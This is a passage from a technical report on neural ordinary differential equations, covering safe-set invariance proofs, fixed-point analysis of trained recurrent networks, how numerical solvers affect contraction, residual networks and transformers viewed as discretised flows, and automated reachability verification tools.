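The first term is the energy lost to friction, and the second is the energy the input adds. If a region around a minimum of H has a boundary of constant energy, an input cannot push the state out of it as long as the input's size is at most ∇HᵀR∇H/|Gᵀ∇H| at every boundary point. H can have several minima, so one model can have several safe regions.

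The size of the tolerated input isn't guaranteed in advance and can be zero. Consider an oscillator with position q, velocity v and H = (q² + v²)/2, on which the input acts as a force. If friction of strength 0.3 acts only on the velocity, the ratio is 0.3|v|, which approaches zero near the turning points. If the same friction also acts on the position, the ratio is at least 0.3 on the circle H = ½. A physical oscillator has friction only on its velocity, but a learned model with its own internal state can have friction on both.

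### What the user has to supply

All of these proofs require someone to choose the safe set. This is straightforward for the range of a robot's joint, but much harder for a requirement such as "drive safely", which has to be written as a condition on the state. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) proves invariance for an equation that generates a robot's planned path, so the proof applies to the robot's actual motion only if the robot follows that path.

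In the classification version of FI-ODE, V depends on the correct class, which is unknown for a new picture. A user can instead run the check for the class the model predicts. If the check succeeds, no change to the picture within the radius alters the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

For a controller, the model of the machine must also be right. The 2% range in the segway test covers errors in the constants, but not effects the equations omit, such as a delay in the motor. If the omitted effects change the velocity by at most d, the proof can cover them by requiring V to fall at a rate of at least L_V d on the boundary. The user then has to justify d for every state on the boundary, including states the real machine has never visited. Betteti and colleagues' certificate applies to the internal state of the learned model, so extending it to a real drone also requires a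 bound on the mismatch between the model and the drone.

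## What do fixed points and attractors reveal about what a model computes?

Proofs of invariance show which states a model can't reach, but not how it arrives at an answer. To learn how, researchers study the model's equilibria, which many papers call fixed points. A stable equilibrium, or attractor, can store an answer. Unstable equilibria can mark where nearby states move toward different answers.

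### A one-bit memory

The single unit

dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x)

appeared in earlier sections with w = 2. It is at equilibrium where x = w tanh(x). For w between 0 and 1, the curve w tanh(x) stays below the line x for every positive x, so 0 is the only equilibrium. For w above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once on each side of zero, which gives three equilibria. With w = 2 they are 0 and about ±1.9.

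The unit stops contracting at the same threshold, w = 1. Below it, the unit contracts at rate 1 − w, so the effect of any past input fades. With w = 0.5, this effect at least halves every 1.4 units of time. Above w = 1, the unit can store one bit indefinitely by staying near either the positive or the negative equilibrium.

An input has to be strong enough to change the bit. Suppose the unit with w = 2 rests at 1.9, and we add a constant input u to its velocity. For positive x, −x + 2 tanh(x) is never above 0.533, so any input below −0.533 eventually pushes the state through zero. A weaker negative input only shifts the resting point. An input of −1 has to last about 3.1 units of time to push the state through zero, and the state then continues to −1.9 without further input.

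### Finding the equilibria of a trained network

A plot shows every equilibrium of a single unit, but in a network with hundreds of units one has to search for them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a search method for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into each other and so carry a state through time:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
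2. Starting from many of these states, minimise q(x) = ½|f(x)|², which is half the squared speed.
3. Sort the results. A point where q is zero, up to numerical error, is an equilibrium. A point where q is small but not zero is a slow point, where the state barely moves during the task.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point to find the directions in which nearby states return, leave or hardly move.
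5. Vary the input and check that the network responds as this picture predicts.

Running a model forward finds only stable equilibria, and running it backward finds only those that repel in every direction. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. *JEDI* (2026) still uses a version of this method on recurrent models of brain activity.

Two units that inhibit each other show how a saddle can act as a decision point:

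dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 2 tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 2 tanh(x₁)

At the origin, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are −3 and 1, so near the origin x₁ + x₂ decays quickly while x₁ − x₂ grows. If x₁ starts above x₂, the state ends near (1.9, −1.9), and if x₁ starts below x₂, it ends near (−1.9, 1.9). Small differences grow at rate 1, so the state takes about 4.6 more units of time to settle when the initial difference is 100 times smaller.

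Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units. The network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each. A search started from 600 recorded states found 26 equilibria. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When they gradually strengthened a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and finally switched to a different stable equilibrium.

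An equilibrium can also explain motion that never comes near it. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. For each input, the network had an unstable equilibrium in the middle of the oscillation, and the imaginary part of the equilibrium's unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency.

Such a search can miss equilibria, because it finds only the points that the minimisation reaches. Sussillo and Barak also chose simple tasks, and left open whether the method would work on more complex ones.

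### Remembering a continuous value

A network that has to remember any number between −1 and 1 needs a continuous range of resting states, but these can be slow points instead of exact equilibria if the task is short. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to average the last two pulses it received, so it had to store two numbers. The network had only two equilibria, which alone would have revealed little about how it did the task. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet that held both numbers. The state drifted along this sheet in runs of 1,000 seconds without input, but a normal trial took only about 30 seconds.

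Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, applied this kind of analysis to neural ODEs. Their model is

τ dh/dt = G(h, u) ⊙ (−h + F(h, u)),

where h is the state, u is the input, τ sets the time scale, and F and G are networks. G outputs a gate between 0 and 1 for each unit, and ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. Since the gates are positive, they can't create or remove an equilibrium. However, at an equilibrium they multiply the rows of the Jacobian, so small gates bring its eigenvalues close to zero. The state then stays almost where it is, as a continuous memory requires.

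In the three-channel task, the models received pulses of any size between −1 and 1. With six state dimensions, only the gated neural ODE reached a mean squared error below 0.01. An ordinary neural ODE and three kinds of recurrent network stayed at 0.025 or above.

With two channels and two state dimensions, the gated model's whole vector field can be plotted. The slow points roughly filled a square from −1 to 1. When one channel ranged from −2 to 2, they filled a rectangle. In another version, the pulses arrived in pairs whose combined size, √(c₁² + c₂²), was between 1 and 2. The slow points then formed a disc of radius about 2, including the centre, where the training data had no examples.

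From the disc, we would expect the model to handle smaller pairs of pulses too, but not larger ones. This was largely correct. The error was 0.005 for sizes between 0.5 and 1, and 0.490 for sizes between 2 and 4. For sizes below 0.5 it rose to 0.028, because the model tended to treat small pulses as no input. The disc shows which values the model can hold, but not whether a pulse will move the state to the right one.

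This kind of picture is harder to get for larger models. Three dimensions are enough in principle for the three-channel task, but Kim and colleagues found that it took more than ten directions to account for 90% of the variation in the states of trained 100-dimensional networks.

### What the four properties rule out

Continuity rules out few behaviours. Trajectories can't cross each other, and they can't reach an equilibrium in finite time, but they can still cycle or, in three or more dimensions, behave chaotically.

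A contracting, time-independent model has only one equilibrium for each constant input, so it can't store several answers.

An order-preserving model can have many equilibria, but no cycle can attract the trajectories around it. Hirsch proves this in *Systems of Differential Equations That Are Competitive or Cooperative II*. The paper also proves that almost every bounded trajectory converges to an equilibrium if the model's Jacobian is irreducible, which means that every unit influences every other, directly or through other units. "Almost every" means that the starting states of any exceptions have zero total volume. *Prevalent Behavior of Strongly Order Preserving Semiflows* (Enciso, Hirsch and Smith, 2006) restates similar convergence results using prevalence, a version of "almost every" that also works in infinite-dimensional spaces.

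The two mutually inhibiting units meet Hirsch's conditions once we replace x₂ by −x₂. Their trajectories are bounded because tanh never exceeds 1 in absolute value. We therefore know, without running the model, that it converges to a fixed point, its answer, from almost every starting state.

A strict Lyapunov function also rules out cycles, because V would have to return to its starting value after a full turn, but it only falls. If we require just that V falls wherever f isn't zero, V can have several minima. For the single unit we can use

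V = x²/2 − w ln cosh(x),

whose slope is −f(x), so that dV/dt = −f(x)². With w at most 1, V has one valley, at zero. With w = 2 it has two, at about ±1.9, and the ridge between them is 0.65 higher than their floors. For most trained networks, nobody knows such a function, and one may not exist.

### Classifiers that stop early

The number of equilibria may have almost no effect on a model that stops at T = 1. With w = 0.99, the single unit contracts and has one equilibrium. With w = 1.01, it has three, at 0 and about ±0.17. The two vector fields never differ by more than 0.02, so the disturbance bound for contracting models implies that the outputs at T = 1 differ by at most 0.02 from any given starting state. Only the unit with w = 1.01 stores a bit in the long run, but a classifier that reads the state at T = 1 would hardly be affected by this difference.

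Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues investigated a classifier with one known equilibrium per class. It uses a construction from Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*. The vector field is

f(x) = −x + Aσ(Bx + b) + d,

where σ is an activation function. For f to be zero at a chosen state p, A must satisfy Aσ(Bp + b) = p − d. This condition is linear in A, so the method can compute one part of A from the chosen equilibria and leave the rest free for training. The equilibria then stay in place whatever values the free part takes, but they are not necessarily stable.

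The classifier in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) runs a neural ODE from the input until time T, then chooses the class whose equilibrium is nearest to the final state. The paper reports that the classifier is about as accurate as a standard network with the same number of parameters, but needs more computation. Its main advantage is supposed to be interpretability.

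On two interleaved spirals, the model was 92.2% accurate at T = 1.2. Both equilibria were stable, but near one of them the slowest direction decayed at a rate of only 0.67. At that rate, a displacement in that direction shrinks only to 45% of its original size by T, so many trajectories were still far from the equilibrium when the run ended. But for half of the test points, the predicted class had stopped changing by t = 0.12. On more tightly wound spirals, 40% of the test points switched between the right and wrong class at least twice, compared with 8% on the simpler ones.

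Running the model on the tighter spirals until t = 30 instead of 2.4 left its accuracy at 93.9%, so its answers agreed with its long-run behaviour. But the equilibria don't explain why a particular input ends up in one class. Explaining that requires examining how the flow separates the inputs early in the run.

A two-dimensional flow can't completely separate a disc from a ring around it, as the section on continuity explained. The model was still 93.4% accurate on this task, but none of the disc's test points ended near their intended equilibrium. They went to another stable equilibrium, which training had created inside the disc. This equilibrium was closer to the disc's intended equilibrium than to the ring's, so the model usually gave the right answer. The same thing happened in all six training runs. With a third dimension, 94% of the disc's points ended near the intended equilibrium,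 and accuracy rose to 99.5%. Fixed-point analysis showed that the two-dimensional model wasn't using one of its intended equilibria, which couldn't be seen from its accuracy alone.

The boundaries between regions of attraction determine where each input ends up, but they are hard to find in high dimensions. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a network to approximate a function ψ that is zero exactly on such a boundary and grows along trajectories as dψ/dt = λψ, with λ above zero. They also use ψ to design pushes that move a state across the boundary. If a classifier stops at T, however, its decision boundary depends on its answers at T and may differ from the boundary between regions of attraction.

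### Learned equilibria and real ones

When a neural ODE models a physical process, its equilibria are also predictions about that process. Pacifico and colleagues tested this on a model of two competing species, which has two stable equilibria, a saddle and one equilibrium that repels in every direction. With only 200 data points, ordinary networks gave every equilibrium the right type and sent all 500 test trajectories towards the right outcome. But the networks placed the equilibria slightly off, so their long-run errors never disappeared. Fixing the equilibria at their true positions in advance removed this error, but that requires knowing those positions.

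Borderline cases are less reliable, such as centres, which trajectories circle without approaching or leaving. The real part of the eigenvalues at a centre is exactly zero, so a tiny error in the learned Jacobian can make it positive or negative. *Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) reports a learned vector field that turned a centre into weakly unstable spirals. A short-term prediction could still look accurate, because trajectories on a weakly unstable spiral move away slowly.

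### Describing trajectories by their shape

Another approach is to describe the trajectory directly. *No Equations Needed* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes Semantic ODE, a model that first predicts a curve's shape from its starting value, for example "rises to a peak, falls, then levels off". It also predicts numbers such as the height and time of the peak and the final level, then draws a smooth curve that matches this description.

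They illustrate the method with measurements of a drug's concentration in the blood. The fitted model predicted the same sequence of shapes for every starting value, with a peak that rose steadily from 0.6 to 1.3 as the starting value increased. It predicted a final level close to zero but not exactly zero, although the drug should eventually disappear. After the researchers set this level to zero and retrained the model, its error beyond the time range of the training data fell from 0.033 to 0.015. A conventional method that fits an equation with up to 15 terms had an error of 78 beyond that range.

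Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also compared their method's prediction errors with those of eight others on five systems. On the drug data with little noise, their method had an error of 0.015 and a neural ODE had an error of 0.036. With more noise, the two were almost equal, at 0.197 and 0.203. These figures measure only accuracy. The evidence that people can understand the model is the drug example, in which a reader can see the peak and the final level without analysing an equation.

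Semantic ODE handles only one variable and can't describe oscillations that continue forever. Despite its name, it predicts curves without solving a differential equation, so two predicted curves can cross. The theorems about flows therefore don't apply to it, and any guarantee has to come from the shapes and numbers its designers allow.

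## Do the properties survive numerical solution?

The theorems in the previous sections apply to the exact flow, but users run a numerical solver. If the solver's output is proven to be within e of the exact output for every input, we can correct the bounds by widening a box, as in the section on order preservation, by e on every side and adding 2e to a bound on the distance between two outputs. In practice few users compute e, and if the solver's steps are too long, a property such as contraction can fail completely.

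### Two calculations

The rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ moves every state around a circle and preserves all distances. An Euler step follows the tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle. Each step of length h multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²). After 100 steps of 0.1, the state is 1.64 times as far from the origin as it started. With 1,000 steps of 0.01, which cover the same time, the factor is 1.05.

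In the two-unit network, an Euler step multiplies small differences by the matrix I + hJ. With h = 1 this matrix is WD, whose absolute row sums are at most 0.9, so every step shrinks maximum-norm distances to at most 0.9 times their previous size. With h = 3 it is −2I + 3WD. Where both coordinates are large, the slopes in D are almost zero and the matrix is close to −2I, so small differences roughly double and change sign. From (10, 10), the first coordinate goes to −17.3, 31.9 and then −61.1, while the exact flow converges to the origin.

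Euler's method keeps the equilibria in place, because x + hf(x) = x exactly when f(x) = 0, but it can change their stability. With steps of length 3, the network's eigenvalue of −0.9 at the origin becomes 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 per step, so the origin repels nearby states.

### How short the steps must be

In the maximum norm, the condition follows from the row totals that define the logarithmic norm. Suppose the model contracts at rate c and every diagonal entry of J is at least −a. If h is at most 1/a, the diagonal entries of I + hJ are nonnegative. The absolute values in each row then sum to at most 1 − ch, so every Euler step contracts. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same argument to columns, which gives contraction in the 1-norm.

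For the two-unit network, a is 1. Steps of up to 1 also preserve order in the original network, because I + hJ then has no negative entries, and they keep the state in the box where both coordinates are between −1 and 1, because the new state is (1 − h)x + hW tanh(x), a weighted average of two points in the box. A step of length 3 from (1, −1) lands outside the box, at x₁ = −1.77.

In Euclidean distance, let Δx be the difference between two states and Δf the difference between their velocities. After one step,

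|Δx + hΔf|² = |Δx|² + 2hΔx·Δf + h²|Δf|² ≤ (1 − 2hc + h²L²)|Δx|²,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The factor is below 1 if

h < 2c/L².

*A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (2021) also gives this condition for weighted Euclidean norms. The condition is exact for some systems, such as dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 2x₂, dx₂/dt = 2x₁ − x₂, which has c = 1 and L² = 5, so the limit is 0.4. At h = 0.4 an Euler step preserves distances, and at h = 0.5 it stretches them by a factor of 1.12. For the two-unit network, the condition is stricter than necessary. It allows steps up to 0.45, but a step of 1 still shrinks Euclidean distances to at most 0.73 of their previous size.

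Both conditions require smaller steps when some part of the model decays quickly. This affects the construction −γx + φ(x) from the section on building in contraction. If a loose Lipschitz bound raises γ to 1,000, the maximum-norm condition may require steps of about 0.001.

Implicit solvers avoid the limit. The implicit Euler method chooses the new state y so that y = x + hf(y), which means that it uses the velocity at the end of the step. Multiplying the difference between two such equations by Δy gives |Δy|² ≤ |Δy||Δx| − hc|Δy|², so

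|Δy| ≤ |Δx|/(1 + hc)

for any step length. The implicit midpoint method uses the velocity at (x + y)/2. A similar calculation shows that it never increases Euclidean distances if the flow doesn't, and it preserves lengths exactly in the rotation above. It can contract very slowly, however. For dx/dt = −x, a single step of length 100 leaves 96% of a difference.

Implicit Euler requires the computer to solve an equation for y in every step. It can also add contraction that the flow doesn't have. For example, it shrinks solutions of the rotation equation to 0.61 of their original size after 100 steps of 0.1, so contraction in the numerical solution doesn't prove that the underlying equation contracts.

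Once the steps are short enough, contraction limits the total numerical error. Let M be a bound on the acceleration d²x/dt² along trajectories. A single Euler step from an exact state has an error of at most ½h²M, and each later step multiplies that error by at most 1 − ch. The accumulated error is therefore at most hM/(2c), however long the model runs. For the two-unit network in the box above, M is about 1.1 in the maximum norm. With h = 0.01, the error is at most 0.0055 at T = 1 and at most 0.055 at any later time. Without contraction, the general bound grows exponentially with T.

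Adaptive solvers choose the step length from the state, so two almost identical inputs may get different numbers of steps, and the outputs can jump by up to 2e. The program therefore isn't strictly continuous, even if the flow is.

### Models that depend on their solver

So far the solver has approximated the flow of a fixed vector field, but during training its errors can become part of what the model learns. In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs on three concentric rings of points, with the inner and outer rings in the same class. A model trained with Euler steps of length ½ was very accurate. When they halved the step length for testing, which should bring the result closer to the exact flow, accuracy dropped sharply. A model trained with short steps kept its accuracy.

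The coarse model was accurate because its computed trajectories crossed each other, which exact trajectories can't do. A solver with long steps can move points across a ring in one jump, so the limit on separating a disc from a ring (see the section on continuity) doesn't apply to it. The guarantees don't apply either, because the program no longer approximates the flow of its vector field.

Crossing is easy to miss because it can occur at one step length but not at longer or shorter ones. Ott and colleagues constructed a field in which Euler trajectories crossed at step length ½, but not at 1 or at a step shorter than ½. Accuracy can also drop when the step is shortened, even if no trajectories cross. In another example, four points travel along widening ellipses at increasing speed. With steps of about 0.003, the accumulated errors happen to leave the two classes on opposite sides of a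 line, but with steps of 0.0003, no line separates them. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the classifier relies on numerical error, but not that its trajectories cross.

The effect also appeared with adaptive solvers on the CIFAR-10 photographs when the training error tolerance was too loose. These solvers estimate their own error, and they can badly underestimate it if the vector field isn't smooth enough.

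Below some critical step length, accuracy stopped depending on the solver. To find that length, Ott and colleagues compared the training solver with a more exact one every 50 training iterations. They halved the step length if the solvers' accuracies differed by more than 0.1, and otherwise increased it by 10%. The table combines their results with those in an earlier version of the paper, *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020). The first column gives the range containing the critical number of evaluations of f per run.

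| Data | Critical evaluations | Accuracy, fixed steps | Evaluations, adjusted steps | Accuracy, adjusted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric rings | 65–129 | 98.7% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| Particle in three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |

The two artificial tasks needed shorter steps than the images did, so how hard a data set is for people is a poor guide to the step length it needs.

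This check is useful but weak. It allows a difference of ten percentage points on one batch of data, and two solvers with equal accuracy can still give different predictions for individual inputs. It also can't show that the learned equation is correct. In the particle task, the true process settles into one of three valleys, but the trained model's vector field had no such resting points and instead pushed the classes towards different regions.

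*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the data do come from a differential equation, training looks for a vector field whose numerical solution matches the data, and this isn't the true field. In the rotation example, suppose the data give the state every 0.1 units of time and the model takes one Euler step between measurements. The learned velocity has to point slightly inward for each step to land back on the circle. The field that fits the data perfectly therefore contracts at a rate of 0.05, although the real process preserves all distances. A contraction test on this model would succeed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the real process contracts.

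Zhu and colleagues prove that the learned field differs from the true one by at most a constant times hᵖ, where h is the solver's step size and p is its order, plus a term for the remaining training error. The theorem requires smooth fields and a short time between measurements. Euler's method has order 1 and the explicit midpoint method has order 2, and in tests on a pendulum the measured orders were 1.01 and 1.97. Zhu and colleagues also show that explicit Runge–Kutta methods, which include both of these solvers, can't in general recover a conservation law such as constant energy. Anyone drawing conclusions about a physical process from the learned field therefore has to add the solver's error to the other errors in the model.

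### When a deep residual network approaches a flow

A residual network takes a fixed number of steps, and nobody can shorten them after training. But one can ask what happens as networks get deeper. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks with N layers in which layer n computes

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ, θₙ)/N,

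where θₙ are the layer's weights. They connect the layers by a vector field that varies smoothly with depth and agrees with each layer at its own depth. The distance between the network and the flow is then at most

C(exp(L) − 1)/(2NL),

where L is the field's Lipschitz constant and C bounds the acceleration along trajectories.

Despite the factor 1/N, the gap may not close as the network gets deeper, because C includes the rate at which the field changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, this rate grows in proportion to N and cancels the 1/N. For example, suppose the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1, and f is θ². Every layer adds 1/N, so the network adds 1 in total. If we interpolate the weights, they pass through zero between each pair of layers and the flow adds only ⅓, so the gap is ⅔ at every depth.

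That gap comes from the choice of interpolation. If we interpolate the corrections θ² instead of the weights, the speed is always 1 and the gap disappears. More generally, we can hold each layer's weights constant over its time step. Each layer is then one Euler step of its own equation, and the total error falls as 1/N if the corrections and their Lipschitz constants stay bounded, even if the weights jump abruptly between layers. But each network then has its own flow, and these flows approach a single one as the depth increases only if the weights approach a fixed function of depth.

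Training can preserve this smoothness. For networks in which f is linear in the state, Sander and colleagues prove that neighbouring layers stay within a constant times 1/N of each other throughout training if they start that close and the initial loss is small. The network then approaches a neural ODE at the rate 1/N. In *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with Constant Weights*, Avelin and Nyström (2019) prove the same rate for nonlinear networks in which all layers share their weights. Their result covers the expected weights and loss during training, but they use a continuous approximation of gradient descent and limit large weights.

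The design of ordinary residual networks doesn't guarantee that they meet these conditions. Sander and colleagues tested one consequence by trying to recompute a network's earlier states from its later ones, as one can with a flow. Training this way failed on a 101-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even though they used the method only in a part with 23 blocks. It worked for much deeper networks that they had first trained with shared weights. After they let the weights differ between blocks in a network with 100 blocks per stage, ImageNet accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%.

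These results from 2022 suggest that networks of ordinary depth take steps too large for exact reversal to be a good approximation. Success at large depth is weaker evidence of a flow, because reversing the layers requires small steps but doesn't require the weights to vary smoothly with depth.

### Transferring a proof from one model to the other

Limits at infinite depth don't help someone who has to verify a particular network. Sayed and colleagues instead bound the gap for a single residual block, y = u + f(u), and the neural ODE with the same f, run from u to time 1. Their starting point is Taylor's theorem. The block contains the first two terms of the expansion, u and f(u), so the gap is the second-order remainder. Since the velocity is f(x), the acceleration is J(x)f(x), and the paper writes the gap as

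½J(x(t*)) f(x(t*))

at some unknown time t* between 0 and 1.

For a model with several coordinates, this formula isn't correct as stated, because each coordinate can require a different t*. The rotation is a counterexample. From (1, 0), the flow reaches (0.540, 0.841) at time 1 and the block gives (1, 1), so the gap is (−0.460, −0.159), of length 0.486. The acceleration always has length 1, so half of it has length 0.5, and no single t* gives the right gap. The first coordinate matches at t* = 0.404 and the second at t* = 0.323.

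The integral form of the remainder repairs the argument:

gap = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) J(x(s)) f(x(s)) ds.

The weights 1 − s add up to ½, so the gap is a weighted average of the values of ½Jf along the trajectory. A convex set that contains all these values also contains their average. Sayed and colleagues enclose these values in a box, which is convex, so their final bound holds.

To verify the neural ODE through the residual block, they proceed as follows:

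1. Compute a reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to 1.
2. Enclose all values of ½J(x)f(x) over the tube in a box.
3. Enclose the outputs of the residual block.
4. Add the error box to this set, by combining every point of one with every point of the other.
5. Check whether the result lies in the safe set. If it does, the neural ODE is safe. If it doesn't, the answer is unknown.

To verify the block through the neural ODE, they enclose the neural ODE's outputs in step 3 and add the negative of the error box.

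Their five-dimensional example approximates a system with an attracting fixed point. Each input coordinate could vary by about 10% in either direction. The error box extended at most 0.064 from zero in any coordinate, compared with 0.64 under an earlier bound they adapted from Sander and colleagues. With the smaller bound, they proved that the first two output coordinates stay in the safe range for both models, inferring each model's safety from the other's. With the larger bound, neither proof succeeded. The error box was necessary because some outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the set computed for the residual block.

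The earlier bound is about ten times larger mostly because it multiplies 0.064 by (exp(L) − 1)/L, which is about 10 for L = 3.62. This factor accounts for errors from earlier layers growing in later ones, but a single block has no earlier layers.

The method also saves less work in practice than it seems to. Both directions need the reachable tube of the neural ODE, which already contains the ODE's outputs at time 1, so a user with a tight tube can check the neural ODE directly. Checking the block instead helps if the available tube is too loose for a direct check but good enough to bound the remainder. The other direction can help if someone has already verified the neural ODE and wants to deploy the block, which takes less compute to run.

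The method covers one block with a fixed, smooth f. Sayed and colleagues leave several blocks and ReLU units to future work. With several blocks, one could bound the remainder of each, but its error would pass through the later blocks and may grow there.

The remainder is at most L/2 times the highest speed along the trajectory, so for L = 2 it can be as large as the correction itself. For example, the block with f(x) = −2x from the section on continuity sends 1 to −1, while its flow sends 1 to 0.14.

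### Transformers as discretised flows

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also add corrections to a running state. The state X contains one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each block first adds the output of an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and then the output of a small feedforward network.

*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) multiplies both corrections by a step length h. If the layers are samples of fixed functions of depth, one block then differs from the corresponding flow by an error proportional to h² on bounded regions. But the actual transformer has h = 1, where an estimate for small h gives no useful number. Calling each of 32 blocks a step of 1/32 doesn't reduce the error, because the vector field then has to be 32 times larger.

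Other recent results bound the error over the whole depth. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) defines a flow by holding each layer's weights constant during its step, and proves that the transformer's distance from this flow is at most a constant times the step length. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens converge to a single flow, again provided that the layer weights approach a fixed path in depth.

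Standard initialisation works against this because it draws each layer's weights independently, so neighbouring layers start out unrelated however deep the network is. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that no well-behaved random function of depth has independent values at arbitrarily close depths, so the limit can't be a transformer of finite width. Its proposed limit is infinitely wide as well as infinitely deep.

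The limit also depends on the size of the corrections. If N independent random corrections each have size 1/N, their sum is about 1/√N and vanishes as N grows, whereas corrections of size 1/√N have a sum that stays at about 1. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) accordingly associates the 1/N scale with an ordinary differential equation and the 1/√N scale with a stochastic differential equation, in which random pushes continue at every depth. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) bounds the mean squared distance between a transformer and such a stochastic limit. One term of the bound falls in proportion to 1/N, but the whole bound is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the total time.

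The theorems in this report for ordinary differential equations don't apply directly to a stochastic limit. Even where the limit is an ordinary flow, transferring a proof to a trained transformer requires a numerical bound on the gap between the flow and the transformer with its particular weights, and the limit theorems leave the constants in their bounds unspecified. One could try to enclose the remainder block by block, as for a residual block, but attention is only locally Lipschitz, so the enclosure would also need a bound on every state the transformer can reach. It may be easier to skip the flow and bound how much each discrete layer stretches distances.

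## How well can automated tools bound a neural ODE's outputs?

A verification tool takes a trained model, a set of inputs and a set of outputs that count as safe. It returns a proof that every output is safe, an input whose output is unsafe, or "unknown".

The original two-unit network can produce all three. Suppose the input lies within 0.1 of (0, 1) in each coordinate, and the model runs to T = 1. Starting from (0, 1), the model ends with x₁ at about 0.185. It contracts at rate 0.1 in the maximum norm, so every other output lies within 0.1 exp(−0.1), or about 0.091, of that output in each coordinate. Therefore x₁ can't exceed 0.276.

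- If the safe limit for x₁ is 0.28, this bound proves that the model is safe.
- If the limit is 0.25, the input (0.1, 1.1) is a counterexample, because it ends with x₁ at about 0.259.
- If the limit is 0.27, every output is safe, but the bound is too loose to show it, so the verdict is "unknown".

Splitting the input box can resolve the third case. If we divide it into four by halving each side, the outputs from each smaller box lie within about 0.045 of the output from that box's centre. The bound on x₁ falls to 0.267, which is enough for a proof.

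### Boxes, zonotopes and star sets

The tools differ partly in the shapes they use to enclose the states. A box gives each coordinate a lower and an upper limit. A zonotope consists of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where c is a centre, the vectors vᵢ are fixed directions, and each αᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set by the same formula, but allows any list of linear inequalities to constrain the αᵢ. A triangle is a star set but not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

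A linear map sends a zonotope to a zonotope and a star set to a star set, so these shapes can follow a linear flow exactly. Boxes usually can't, because an upright box can't turn with the set inside it (see the section on order preservation). When the flow rotates, each box includes states that the model never reaches, and the next step carries those states forward too. The boxes therefore keep growing, which is called the wrapping effect.

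Zonotopes reduce the wrapping effect but don't remove it when the flow is nonlinear. In that case, a tool typically approximates the flow by a linear one over a short time and enlarges the set to cover the error. Each enlargement adds directions, and the tool eventually must merge some to save memory, which enlarges the set again. NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial for one such tool, describes the choice of the maximum number of directions as a trade-off between precision and memory.

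### Statistical confidence

Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, avoid the wrapping effect by going back to the original inputs for every time at which they need a bound. Their method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), encloses the outputs from a ball of inputs in an ellipsoid centred on the output of the central input. It therefore has to find only how far from this centre an output can be. By continuity, the furthest output comes from the surface of the ball, so the search covers only the surface:

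1. Pick a random point on the surface, run the model, and use gradients to look for a nearby input whose output is further from the centre.
2. Let D be the largest distance found so far, and choose a tolerance μ slightly above 1.
3. Around each point tried, draw a cap on the surface within which no output can be further away than μD. If the point's own output is at distance d and the flow stretches distances there by at most λ, the cap's radius is (μD − d)/λ.
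4. Stop when the probability that some cap contains the worst input reaches the chosen confidence.

For example, if D = 1, μ = 1.1, d = 0.9 and λ = 2, the cap has radius 0.1. If each cap covers 1% of the surface, 299 random points give 95% confidence.

The confidence refers to the random choice of points. At 95%, up to one run in 20 may produce an ellipsoid that misses some outputs, and the user can't tell which ones. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, consider any chance of a miss unacceptable for safety-critical systems. But raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only about 4.6 times as many points. The number of dimensions is a bigger problem, because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with it. In 12 dimensions, halving the radius of a cap divides the area it covers by about 2,000.

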